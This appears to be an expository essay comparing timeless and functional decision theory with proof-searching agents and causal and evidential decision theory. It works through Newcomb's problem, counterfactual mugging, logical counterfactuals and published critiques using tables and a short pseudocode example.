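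Even when every proof is available, the agent can get a poor result. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, learns that the human writes 9, and writes 1. This is another example of Dai's "stupid winners", since the player who can't predict the other gets $9. As in Chicken, TDT's answer would depend on the graph.

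### How proof-searching agents differ from TDT

A proof-searching agent considers anything that follows logically from its supposed output, while TDT changes only what lies downstream of the output node. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* was a reply to Drescher's proposal for an agent that picks whichever act implies the facts it likes best. Proof-searching agents are much closer to that proposal than to TDT.

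In Drescher's puzzle about the acts worth 6 and 7, surgery keeps a TDT agent from making the mistake even if the agent already knows which act it will choose. The repaired proof-searcher lacks this protection, but it avoids the mistake because it can never prove which act it will reject. This may be why TDT seems better suited to people, who often know what they are going to do.

The 2014 procedure also chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do on each possible observation, whereas TDT chooses an act after taking some of its observations into account. So the two can disagree even when every proof is available.

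Altair considers a simpler program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. This program doesn't count as TDT, because it "wastes" cooperation on opponents that cooperate unconditionally. The procedure of Soares and Fallenstein avoids this because it first finds the proof that defecting gives the highest payoff. When Altair wrote, it was an open question whether a formal version of TDT existed for programs that read each other's code.

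One candidate avoids misleading proofs by making no suppositions about itself. It works out how the opponent would treat various simpler programs, and then imitates the most successful one. In Newcomb's problem, it considers a program that always takes one box and another that always takes both. The Predictor would fill the box for the first and leave it empty for the second, so the candidate takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler programs are rules that predict the opponent's move and respond to it. Against an opponent that is a copy of the candidate, they do as follows:

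| Rule | What the copy does against it | Payoff to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | defects | 0 |
| Always defect | defects | 1 |
| Make the same move as the opponent | cooperates | 5 |
| Make the opposite move | defects | 0 |

The candidate therefore imitates the third rule. It first looks for a proof that the opponent will treat the candidate at least as well as the opponent would treat the third rule. If it finds none, it plays a Nash equilibrium. An argument from Löb's theorem shows that two copies can each pass the other's check, so both cooperate. Against a program that always cooperates, the second rule earns 6 and the candidate defects.

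This is what TDT is supposed to do in both cases. However, the candidate needs a limit on the length of proofs (or an oracle) to know when a check has failed. It must also be given its situation divided into its own code, the code of one opponent and a rule for the payoffs. Real situations don't come divided like this, and an agent facing one would first have to work out which parts of the world were agents.

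### The formula of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to graphs when they proposed FDT in 2017. Their formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph that includes nodes for the outputs of functions, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. E means the expected value. The expression inside do(...) is the output of this same formula on these same inputs, so it plays the part of "this computation" in TDT's formula.

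The two formulas differ in what the agent takes as given. The TDT formula includes the "rest of universe" after the bar, while the FDT formula has nothing there and uses x only to identify which output the agent is setting. This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent refuses to pay after tails, but the FDT formula recommends paying because it still counts the $10,000 the agent would have received on heads.

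The formula doesn't specify where G comes from, so in this respect it is no more complete than Altair's algorithm. Given G, the remaining computation is ordinary graph surgery.

### Treating the decision rule as a variable

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, restate FDT with a richer kind of graph. Every ordinary variable has a second variable above it, called its mechanism, which sets how the first one responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, which says what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the forecast, because the Predictor bases its forecasts on what kind of agent it is dealing with. Writing R for the decision rule, the three theories compute:

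| Theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D = d, observations] |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D = d), observations] |
| FDT | E[U \| do(R = r)] |

The extra variables solve a problem that arises when the agent can see what is in the boxes. If the forecast depends on the agent's act and the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting, the graph has a loop. The story may even be contradictory. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would make every forecast of its act wrong, so no Predictor could forecast it reliably. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making the forecast depend on the decision rule instead. The Predictor then forecasts what the agent would do if it saw the million, which is well defined even if the agent never sees it.

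In both versions of Newcomb's problem, the arrow from the rule to the forecast can be an ordinary causal one. A version of CDT that chooses a rule and ignores its observations therefore takes one box without any special notion of causation. But it still defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. The two players have identical source code, which each player's machine translates into a working decision rule, and changing the result on one machine has no physical effect on the other. FDT cooperates because it considers what would happen if the same source code were translated differently on every machine, which would change both players' rules. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with arrows for this kind of dependence a "logical-causal" model.

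They then consider how an agent could obtain the probabilities that each theory requires. An EDT agent could watch similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and outcomes. A CDT agent could randomly assign acts to similar agents, as in a medical trial, provided that the Predictor can't foresee the assignments. But no experiment can make a piece of source code translate differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn the probabilities it needs, and that an answer would require something like a formal theory of logical causation. The same is true of TDT.

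They suggest conditioning on the decision rule instead of intervening on it. This requires only observations, and as far as they can tell, it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. A defender of TDT is unlikely to accept that exception, since Yudkowsky used his own version of that problem to show why TDT is better than EDT.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued more generally, in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), that a model of the world, such as a causal graph, means something only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learns from its rewards will settle on taking one box, because that gets it the million. It comes to believe that taking one box causes the million to appear, without anyone having to add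 that arrow to its causal graph. But she couldn't see how an agent in counterfactual mugging would learn from experience what the predictor would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

Demski agreed that learning and deciding belong together, but pointed out that an agent that expects no further problems of this kind will take both boxes, because it has no future rewards to gain from taking one. A predictor could predict this and leave the box empty. Kosoy's approach therefore replaces the graph best when the same problem keeps recurring, but TDT's main examples are problems that an agent faces once.

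### Suppositions that cannot be true

The logical counterfactuals that surgery requires are what philosophers call counterpossibles, conditionals with an impossible "if" clause. Some are quite intuitive. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That statement seems sensible, and would still seem sensible if somebody proved that P and NP are different.

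On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so the statement is true whatever B is. "If P were equal to NP, encryption would become stronger" would then be just as true as the claim that encryption would become weaker. An agent that evaluated its options by this account would have the same problem as one that relied on misleading proofs.

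A common extension adds impossible worlds, in which a mathematical falsehood can hold without everything else holding as well. This allows some counterpossibles to be true and others false, as TDT requires. But the truth of each one depends on which impossible worlds are most like ours, and the extended account doesn't determine this by itself.

The ranking of impossible worlds determines what Andy should do in Newcomb's problem. If a world where only Andy takes both boxes is more like ours than one where AndySim does too, Andy should take both. TDT ranks the world where their choices match as closer to ours, because it preserves the rule that a computation has only one output. That is reasonable, but the rule doesn't cover a computation that merely resembles Andy's. In such cases, ranking the impossible worlds is as hard as deciding which arrows to draw in the graph.

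### Whether the versions agree

MacDermott and colleagues also define an "updateful" FDT, which uses a logical-causal model but conditions on everything the agent has observed. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had published it before. It sounds like TDT, but TDT conditions only on what isn't downstream of the output node. The table compares the versions, with an answer derived from the formula where the original papers don't discuss a problem:

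| Problem | TDT, as Yudkowsky described it | Proof search over policies | FDT formula | Updateful FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, exact simulation | one box | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | one box | one box if world() returns averages, otherwise both | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
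| Newcomb's problem, million visible | one box | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | pay if world() returns averages | pay | refuse |

All the versions agree when the copies are exact and there are no relevant observations. Most of the disagreements in the last two rows are about which observations to keep, and adding a line to the algorithm could settle them. TDT's combination of answers in those rows matches neither form of FDT.

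The agreement among the graph-based versions depends on their users drawing the same graph. Someone who drew the Predictor's forecast as an effect of Andy's character alone, with no arrow from his output, would get "both boxes" from Altair's algorithm and from the FDT formula, and neither procedure has a step to detect the error. A proof search can find the missing link if the Predictor runs Andy's program, even in disguised form. If the Predictor instead uses a rough model of Andy that can return a different answer, there may be no proof to find, in which case the search falls back on alphabetical order.

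## The dispute: a missing theory, or a definite class of algorithms

None of these versions is the algorithm Yudkowsky meant to publish. His 2010 paper promised a formal statement of TDT but ends without one, and people still disagree about how much is missing. Some think TDT and FDT recommend nothing until somebody explains logical counterfactuals. Others answer that CDT has the same gap. One can also read TDT as a single step that many different algorithms share.

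### The presentation that never came

The paper's section "The Timeless Decision Procedure" is about two pages long. In it, Yudkowsky describes the procedure in one sentence, as a computation that works out how good the universe would be for each of its own possible outputs and returns the best one. He then writes that he will "delay the formal presentation" because he wants to add some significant extra steps and thinks readers need to see a worked problem first to understand why. The rest of the section goes through Newcomb's problem informally. The next and last section is about free will and what it means to change the future, and ends with a proposal to speak of decisions as determining outcomes instead of changing them. The paper ends there, without giving the formal algorithm or the extra steps.

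One reader complained about this in 2010, having read about 25 of the 111 pages and then skipped ahead to the section on the procedure, hoping for an equation with "you know, variables and things". The reader's copy ended with a note that the manuscript had been cut off there. A later, tidier copy dropped the note but didn't add the algorithm. Another commenter agreed that the paper had no technical rigour, but thought the mathematics would be almost incoherent without the prose.

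The complaint is fair as a criticism of the paper, but Yudkowsky had already given a formula in two posts the year before. That formula does not include the extra steps, which he says are related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of "ratifiability". A choice is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it once it was sure it would make that choice. Such a step could change some verdicts. In MacAskill's bomb problem, an agent that treats the bomb as evidence prefers Right when it expects to take Left, and Left when it expects to take Right. Neither choice is ratifiable, so a rule against unratifiable choices would leave the agent with no permissible act.

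Yudkowsky had admitted to other gaps in 2009. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that he couldn't yet say how to draw graphs for computations that are "uncertainly correlated" with each other, and he didn't explain what it means to set up the graph correctly.

In the comments, Yudkowsky described how difficult the correlated cases could become. An agent whose reasoning resembles that of a large group has a strong reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because its defection would make its opponent much more likely to defect. An agent in a small group has a weaker reason and might do better by defecting. But if all small groups reason this way, their shared reasoning makes them one large group. The size of the agent's group therefore depends partly on what its members conclude from that size. He said his understanding here was still shaky, and that there was a lot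 of this he wouldn't try in real life.

By 2010, Yudkowsky also doubted that graphs suited this purpose. In a chain of physical causes from A through B and C to D, someone who knows A can still learn more about D by observing C. But if A logically implies B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A already proves D. Yudkowsky concluded that the graphs seemed poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs, and left the problem of combining the two kinds of uncertainty for later. His arrow from a computation to a rough simulation of it was a stopgap. He wrote that the arrow would have to be removed if it ever led an agent to imagine a world that the agent could know to be inconsistent.

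### The promissory note

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that without an account of logical counterfactuals, FDT's recommendations are completely indeterminate, even in the examples that are supposed to motivate it. He therefore considers FDT less a new decision theory than a "promissory note". The objection also applies to TDT, because it uses the same kind of counterfactual.

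MacAskill doubts that anyone could keep the promise. He takes Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and tries to imagine the closest world in which it is false. Either mathematics as a whole is different there, along with the laws of nature, which depend on it, or every statement is true, because everything follows from a contradiction. Neither possibility helps anyone decide how many boxes to take.

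Demski gave an example of how much can depend on the missing account when he replied to MacAskill's case of the Predictor that knows only whether people are Scottish or English. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, that the agent is one of them, and that the tale has something to do with why they take both boxes. If the agent had taken one box, perhaps the other readers of the tale would have too.

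To put made-up numbers on this, suppose that 80% of Scots take one box, and that the Predictor fills the opaque box for a Scot with a probability equal to that percentage. If all the readers of the tale would switch together, the percentage would rise to 90%:

| | Tale-readers change with the agent | Only the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 |
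| Both boxes | 0.8 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $801,000 | 0.8 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $801,000 |

Both columns apply the TDT formula correctly but give opposite recommendations, and TDT has no rule for choosing between them. Demski noted that the connection is weak and may not change the forecast, in which case the agent should take both boxes.

Schwarz's objections are more technical. He refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that mathematicians do suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. Someone who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including the contradiction that ends the proof. An FDT agent that had to reason this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million dollars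 and contain a round square.

Schwarz also doubts that an FDT agent's beliefs would obey the laws of probability while the agent supposes that its function returns an output it doesn't actually return. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may logically imply that the function doesn't return that output. The agent would then be certain of some premises and also certain that something they imply is false.

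Neither problem arises for a TDT agent with a finished graph. The graph has nodes for a few variables, such as the output, the forecast and the contents of the box, but none for the axioms of arithmetic, because whoever drew it has already decided which parts of mathematics to ignore. Surgery on the graph produces an ordinary probability distribution over those variables.

Schwarz also asks whether the agent should hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If the agent supposes that FDT recommends one act in Newcomb's problem, FDT's recommendation in an unrelated problem might also change, and the agent could then choose an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. In TDT, the two problems have separate output nodes because they involve different computations, but someone still has to decide whether to connect those nodes before the graph is complete.

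Schwarz says he knows of no good models for supposing impossible propositions, but ordinary mathematics may provide one. Yudkowsky mentions the Rabin–Miller test, which checks whether a number is prime by using randomly chosen smaller numbers called bases. A composite number passes with at most a quarter of the bases, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is at most one in 1,048,576. If a number that has passed ten tests is in fact prime, it is still reasonable to say that it would almost certainly have failed if it had been composite. This counterfactual supposes something mathematically impossible, but we can still attach a number to it. A reader raised a similar example in reply to the June 2026 essay on Bentham's Bulldog.

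The example counts against the view that all such suppositions are meaningless, but it doesn't help much with Newcomb's problem. The one-quarter figure comes from a theorem about all composite numbers and from choosing the bases at random. There is no comparable theorem about how often forecasts would change if people's computations returned something else.

Advocates of FDT accept that they need a better theory of counterfactuals. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares assume that several implementations of one mathematical function would have identical results even in counterfactual cases. They concede that no full theory of such counterfactuals exists yet and that FDT needs one to succeed. Demski considers the difficulty serious enough to seem damning if another approach could avoid it. He regards logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims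 not yet proved or refuted, as significant progress, but so far it has given him only a form of conditional probability closer to EDT than to FDT.

One forum contributor argues that, besides a theory of logical counterfactuals, FDT would need an account of when two programs are similar enough to count as making the same decision. Without that account, the result would be "Self-FDT", which can be relied on to cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

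TDT gives an answer for exact copies because the same computation can't have two results, so the charge that nothing follows from TDT is too strong. But MacAskill is right about the usual version of Newcomb's problem, which doesn't specify how the Predictor works.

### Whether causal decision theory has the same gap

Demski's main defence is that CDT is just as incomplete, because it also takes the causal structure of a problem as given without explaining how to find it. The obvious reply is that people know how to find physical causes. For example, a researcher can test whether gum protects against abscesses by choosing at random who chews it and comparing the results.

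Demski anticipates this and isn't sure that physical causes are easier to find. He imagines a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself, so its opponent's move always matches its own. The robot could easily infer that it controls the other player, but it would have to investigate further to discover that the two programs run on separate computers and have no physical influence on each other. Ordinary methods for finding causes might therefore produce the arrows that TDT needs, though Demski admits that this would be an accident.

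Yudkowsky calls EDT, CDT and TDT all "unfalsifiable", because the outcome of an act can confirm only the prediction for that act, and the theories disagree about the acts that the agent didn't perform. But he thinks TDT has an advantage when the problem recurs. If Andy usually takes one box, he can take both "just one time for curiosity". A perfect copy of him would become curious too, so the opaque box would be empty, as TDT predicts. A CDT agent normally expects the opaque box to be empty, but if it tries the opposite experiment and knows that it is about to take only that box, it must change its prediction for that round and expect to find the million.

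The defender of CDT in Yudkowsky's paper proposes a different experiment, in which an outside force that the Predictor couldn't have foreseen presses the button for taking only the opaque box. The agent, who would have taken both, gets nothing. This confirms what CDT predicts about taking one box.

Both experiments are legitimate, but they measure different things. A simulation of Andy reproduces his curiosity, which is part of his computation, but not the outside force, which isn't. A trial out of curiosity could also help in drawing a TDT graph. If Andy takes both boxes and the opaque one is still full, as it would be with a Predictor who went by his age, he has some evidence that there should be no arrow from his output to the forecast. This works only if the problem recurs. The curious Andy also runs a slightly different computation from his usual one, so strictly he learns what happens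 in a similar case, not what would have happened in this one.

Yudkowsky argues that to bet sensibly, a CDT agent also has to forecast its own decision while it is still deciding, and that a causal graph doesn't supply this forecast. Suppose that the opaque box has been full on 63 of 100 occasions, and that the agent can press a third button to take both boxes and bet $100 that the opaque one is full, with a return of $500 if it is. A CDT agent that relies on the base rate expects the bet to gain it 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But an agent that presses this button takes both boxes, so the opaque one is almost certainly empty, and the agent loses its $100.

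Demski also argued, more ambitiously, that physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent that imagines the physical world being different must also be imagining that some mathematical fact is different. A commenter replied that a physicist can describe a system by its present state and the rules for how that state changes. To work out what would have happened otherwise, the physicist changes the state at some moment and applies the same rules. This may break a physical law at that moment, but the mathematics stays the same. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

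The 2026 essay on Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that a CDT agent doesn't have to hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed when it considers another act, so it never has to imagine initial conditions that determine one act while it performs a different one. Some readers thought this was too lenient toward CDT. One said Pearl's account of causality was circular, because he never says what an intervention fundamentally is. Another asked whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours, since Lewis's account of counterfactuals depends on there being one.

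CDT's foundations are therefore also unfinished. But the commenter's method of changing the state gives definite answers once someone specifies the state and the rules. TDT has no equally general method for deciding what else changes when a computation returns a different result.

### Reading TDT as a class of algorithms

In the last section of his paper, Yudkowsky writes that if we specify an exact set of beliefs, such as a finished graph, and an exact decision algorithm, the choice is fixed. He is discussing determinism and doesn't apply the point to this dispute, but a defender of TDT could use it to answer the charge that the theory is incomplete.

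On this reading, TDT is the second of two steps. Let D be any procedure that turns a description of a problem into a graph with output nodes, and let T be the surgery and comparison that TDT performs on the graph. The complete algorithm computes

choice = T(D(description))

"TDT" then names a class of algorithms, one for each D. Two of these algorithms can give different answers about the readers of the fairy tale because they construct different graphs, although they process any given graph in the same way.

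Some recent contributions come close to this view. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the essay on Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that FDT may have problems with its definitions but maintains that "we can build defined variants" that do what FDT attempted, and sketches a pragmatic one. The essay had claimed that almost no academic decision theorists accept FDT, and the reply's writer, who is "just barely" a published one, asks to be counted among those who do. In another forum discussion, a commenter said that people probably already have a rough description of what a correct decision theory must contain, but don't have a precise procedure that is ready to run.

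The class may be so large that it has hardly any content. If D can be any procedure, it can draw only one arrow from the output node, to the agent's physical act. T then recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does. D could also draw an arrow from the output node to the gene in Solomon's problem, and T would then recommend giving up gum, as EDT does.

So the class needs some restrictions on D. Yudkowsky supplies several:

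- A computation must have the same result wherever something carries it out faithfully.
- The graph can't contain loops.
- The agent must use the same graph for itself as an outside observer would use for it.

The first of these excludes the graph that imitates CDT when the Predictor runs an exact copy. None of them obviously excludes the arrow to the gene, since an arrow in either direction could represent the correlation between gum and the gene equally well. To exclude it, D has to include some ordinary knowledge about causes, such as that changing people's genes could change what they chew, but not the reverse.

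Algorithms that meet these restrictions give the same answers about exact copies and about genes, but they can give different ones about rough simulations, similar opponents and Scots who read the same stories. Reading TDT as a class of algorithms therefore fixes what it recommends in some cases, but not in most realistic problems with predictors.

Some defenders would narrow the class further by judging the algorithms by their results. Demski thinks FDT, as usually formalised, takes both boxes more often than it should. He prefers to treat these examples as cases that a good account of logical counterfactuals should get right, rather than as objections to the whole project. Yudkowsky likewise judges a rule for counterfactuals by whether it produces rewarding outcomes.

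This is a sensible way to design an agent, because a designer can run different versions against various predictors and compare their winnings. It is less useful in an argument with someone who takes both boxes. If we reject every D that leads to two-boxing, the fact that the remaining algorithms take one box is no longer an independent reason to take one box.

Another possibility is to replace T as well. The commenter who distinguished the rough description from the precise procedure also mentioned a proposal called MUPI. A MUPI agent treats the universe as a program, and is uncertain both which program it is and which policy the agent itself is running. When it considers an act, it shifts its beliefs towards universes in which it performs that act. This avoids logical counterfactuals, but the agent conditions on its act, as an EDT agent does, instead of performing the surgery, so it falls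 outside the class even if it makes many of the same choices.

### A story, a program or a finished graph

Some of the disagreement comes from people having different inputs in mind. The three theories compare as follows:

| Input | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story in words | someone must supply probabilities | someone must supply the causes | someone must supply the causes, the output nodes and their arrows |
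| Source code of the agent and its world | undefined for acts that the agent is certain it won't perform | definite once someone marks the agent's act | definite for exact copies, otherwise often not |
| A finished graph with all its tables | definite, except for ties and acts of probability zero | definite, except for ties | definite, except for ties and some questions about acts and observations |

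None of the theories is a fully specified algorithm for problems described in words. A reader of Newcomb's problem has to decide how the Predictor probably works, just as a reader of a medical problem has to decide what causes what. Demski's comparison with CDT is most convincing on this point.

With source code, the theories are no longer equal. Yudkowsky describes a Predictor that simulates Andy in rooms with walls of many colours, but never in a green room. Nearly all the simulated Andys take one box, so the Predictor is confident that the real Andy, whose room is green, will do the same. A small version looks like this as a program:

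```
world():
    votes := how many of 999 colours c, none of them green, give agent(c) = "one box"
    if votes > 499:  box := 1,000,000;  else:  box := 0
    if agent(green) = "one box":  return box;  else:  return box + 1,000
```

To apply CDT, someone marks agent(green) in the last line as the agent's act. A computer can then replace that one result with "one box" and then with "both boxes", without changing anything else. The contents of the box are the same both times, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

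To apply TDT, we need to know what the other 999 calls would have returned if agent(green) had returned something different. If the agent's code never uses the colour, it is easy to prove that all the calls return the same result. Yudkowsky's paper lets computations share one output node if they provably have the same result, even if they reach it differently. His example is the young Gauss, who saw that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 without adding them one by one. So when the code ignores the colour, the other 999 votes change with Andy's output, and he takes one box.

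But Andy's code may use the colour, for example because green walls make him slightly more cheerful. There may then be no proof that all the calls agree. Yudkowsky thinks we should still expect them to agree, because people who choose for good reasons don't choose by the colour of the walls. That is reasonable, but he gives no procedure for turning this expectation into arrows and probabilities. Also, no program can tell in every case whether two programs provably agree, so even the rule about provable equality needs a limit on how long to search for a proof.

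EDT has a different problem with source code. An agent with enough computing power to run agent(green) would give the act it doesn't return a probability of zero, leaving that act's expected utility undefined. An agent with less computing power can avoid this, but it needs probabilities for what the 999 other calls return, given each result of agent(green).

The claim that CDT has the same gap is therefore mostly wrong when the input is a program. Someone still has to mark the agent's act for CDT, but this is a much smaller task than working out how a thousand related computations depend on one another.

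The charge that nothing follows from TDT no longer applies once the graph is finished. Critics can correctly reply that whoever filled in the tables did the difficult part.

### What a finished graph leaves open

Suppose two exact copies of Andy each choose the left or the right door, and each receives $10 if they choose the same one. Each output is worth $10, so the formula doesn't determine which to return. Any rule for breaking ties will work if both copies use it. But if two programs differ only in that one breaks ties in favour of "left" and the other in favour of "right", they will choose different doors and get nothing, although a graph that gave them a single output node would predict $10 for each. The rule for ties is part of the computation, so a designer has to choose it before anyone can say which programs share a node. The same issue affects one version of UDT, whose copies can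 coordinate reliably only if they search through the possible policies in the same order.

If the copies receive $10 each only when they choose different doors, they need to randomise, as in the Platonia dilemma. Tossing a coin is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, while "left" and "right" are worth nothing. But someone has to include the coin toss in the list of acts. The graph also needs a separate coin for each copy, because two copies using the same random-number program with the same starting value would always get the same result. In Newcomb's problem, the graph would also need to show how the Predictor treats people who toss coins.

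A finished graph also doesn't settle how an agent should treat observed facts downstream of its output. In Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, the second box is transparent and holds a piece of paper with a large number on it. If the number is prime, the agent receives $1,000,000. The Predictor chose a prime only if it expected the agent to leave behind the other box, which holds $1,000. The agent can read the number but can't tell whether it is prime.

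Gardner remarked that nobody can make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either if a fixed computation produces it, although the decision still determines what happens. In the diagram, arrows run from the agent's output to the forecast, and from there to the number on the paper. If the agent holds the number fixed, its choice doesn't affect whether the number is prime, so it should take both boxes. If the agent recomputes the number, it expects a prime when it takes one box and a composite number when it takes both, so it should take one.

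An example from *On Functional Decision Theory* depends on the same question. Schwarz imagines someone who is sure that having a child would make them miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. This person also believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that existing has a value of 100, that having a child lowers that value by 40, and that there is an 80% chance that the father's decision followed from the same computation. If it did not, he would have had a child anyway.

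| | Own existence held fixed | Own existence recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Don't have a child | 100 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

Schwarz counts it against FDT that its followers have children here and lead worse lives than followers of CDT. A TDT agent also has the child if it recomputes everything downstream of its output, as Yudkowsky's 2009 rule for known consequences requires. It does not have the child if "rest of universe" in the formula includes its own existence. Someone who programmed TDT from the formula alone could therefore get either answer from the same graph.
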